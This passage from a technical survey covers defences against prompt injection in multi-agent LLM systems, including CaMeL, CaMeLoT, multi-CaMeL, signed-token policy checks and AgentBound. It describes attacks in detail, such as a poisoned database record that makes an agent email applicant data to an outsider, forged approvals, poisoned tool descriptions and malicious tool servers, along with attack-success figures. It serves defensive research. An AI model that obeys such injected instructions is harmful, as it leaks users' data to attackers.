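CaMeL also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. The planner has to write code for results it has not seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. A request like "deal with whatever is in today's emails" is awkward because the right tool calls depend on text that the planner is not allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a variant that writes the program one line at a time, but the guarantee holds only if the reader's output does not affect what comes next. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter or reword text, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

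### Checking a plan before it runs

With agent skills, the attack graph depends on the task, so nobody can draw the final version beforehand. CaMeL helps because its planner lists every call and branch in a program before the task begins, which serves as a graph of that one task.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns the planner's program into a state diagram and searches it with a model checker, the kind of tool Sheyner's group used on networks in 2002. If a route through the program breaks a rule, the model checker returns that route, and the planner gets a description of it and tries again.

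In one example from a security team, a rule requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, but the planner has left out the approval step. CaMeL would detect the omission only when the program reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any tool runs. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express such a rule because they check one call at a time.

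The early check has less information. In the program that emails the drawings, it can establish that the address will come from the reader, but not what the address will be. A rule against all such recipients would stop the attacker but also prevent the employee from writing to a genuine contact. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's checks during the run for anything that depends on actual values. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any round, so it rejects some safe plans.

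### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects one agent, and giving it to every agent in a team does not protect the team. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed this with three agents that all used CaMeL and ran on GPT-5.2. One queries a database, another sends notifications, and an orchestrator assigns their tasks. The user asks the team to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A malicious record in the database contains an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

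The first two agents behave correctly, and their programs are the same with or without the malicious record. The orchestrator then writes "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and appends the summary. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the attacker's instruction and adds an email to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

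The agents ran without policies, to isolate the question of who controls the calls. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have helped, but a policy that trusts addresses supplied by the user probably would not have, because the notification agent would have recorded the attacker's address as coming from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a team has at least two agents that call one another as tools, and any tool that returns untrusted text, some request will lead one agent to pass that text to another as an instruction. The proof does not show that such requests are common, and it assumes that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass the result to any other.

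The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction for the receiving agent's planner, which the interpreter blocks if any of it came from a tool. The second contains everything derived from tools, as named values that the receiving agent's program can use but its planner never receives. The values keep their tags, so policies can still apply to them later. In the example, the planner would receive only an instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied person.

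To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

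Fewer than ten attacks in total succeeded when each agent used CaMeL, and all of them used boundary laundering. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may reflect limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since the model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks and may have been equally bad at the attacker's tasks.

No attack in the benchmark worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark can't measure any protection CaMeL adds to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks do not adapt, and that attackers who do adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. A company that chooses CaMeL for such a model would therefore be using it to protect against attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

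Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning without seeing the data, and closing the gap between agents adds little to it.

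### A check in front of the last agent

Another way to contain a compromised agent is to check its decisions just before they take effect. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a chain of four components. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to a Researcher that retrieves documents, then to a Validator that approves or rejects the action, and then to an Executor that carries it out. Authority grows along the chain while each agent relies on the previous message, so a forged approval can make the Executor a confused deputy.

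The authorization layer has two checks at the Executor. The first requires a digitally signed token, valid once and only for that task. The second looks up the proposed action in a written policy that no model can influence. The agents handled 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, on a database of 1,000 email records. Each arrangement ran three times with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model.

| Attack | Checks | Unsafe tasks the Validator wrongly passed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
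|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's code replaces the Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Attacker's code replaces the Validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A retrieved document contains a forged approval | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| A retrieved document contains a forged approval | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

These results are less dramatic than they look. In the first attack, which Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, the replacement code approves everything without calling a model, so the 100% figures were guaranteed. The checks then blocked every unsafe task because the policy held the same answers that the researchers used for scoring. A second policy, written by hand without those answers, gave the same result, though the same group wrote both. In the second attack, the model detected the forged approval every time, so the checks had nothing to stop. The forgery still did harm, because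 it led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate work. The checks cannot explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

Safin and colleagues tested the two checks separately against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy alone stopped every attack, while the signed token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign any approval. They didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should matter more.

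They then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes forged claims of approval before the Validator reads the material. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator also began to pass a few unsafe tasks, about three of 72 (4.2%), but the policy blocked them all. These few are better evidence for the policy than the 72 cases in which code had replaced the Validator, because here the policy caught a real mistake by a model.

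The office assistant would need a more detailed policy than Safin and colleagues' hand-written one, which is based only on the kind of action and the resources it touches. If the assistant may read the shared folder and send email, a leak through those two tools consists of permitted actions. To block the leak, the policy would also have to account for where the recipient's address came from, information that CaMeL's tags provide.

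### Permission limits on tool servers

CaMeL and the policy check act before a call reaches a tool server, and neither controls what the server's code does next. AgentBound, the container described in the discussion of servers that change after approval, restricts what that code can do. Bühler and colleagues modelled it on Android, where an app has to declare the permissions it needs.

The main example is a server for Google Maps. Its tool descriptions are harmless, but when the agent asks for details of a place, hidden code sends the request to an address the attacker controls. CaMeL would allow the call because the employee wanted to look up a place. AgentBound would block the connection if the declaration listed only Google's address.

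The developers who checked the automatically generated declarations also confirmed that AgentBound's permissions covered everything their servers needed. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats.

| Attack on the office assistant | CaMeL with a policy on recipients | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the assistant to email the salary list | Stops it | Misses it, because both servers stay within their permissions |
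| The file server's own code reads login keys outside the shared folder | Misses it | Stops it |
| The file server's own code sends documents to its developer | Misses it | Stops it if the server has no network permission |
| The web-fetch server returns a false price | Misses it | Misses it |

Tool poisoning can add calls to CaMeL's plan, because the planner has to read the tools' descriptions to write its program and CaMeL treats them as trusted. AgentBound does not inspect the descriptions, but it limits what those calls can reach. If a poisoned description sends the assistant looking for login keys, the file server still cannot open anything outside its folder. The limit is weakest for the web-fetch tool, whose server needs permission to contact almost any address so that it can open any page the employee names.
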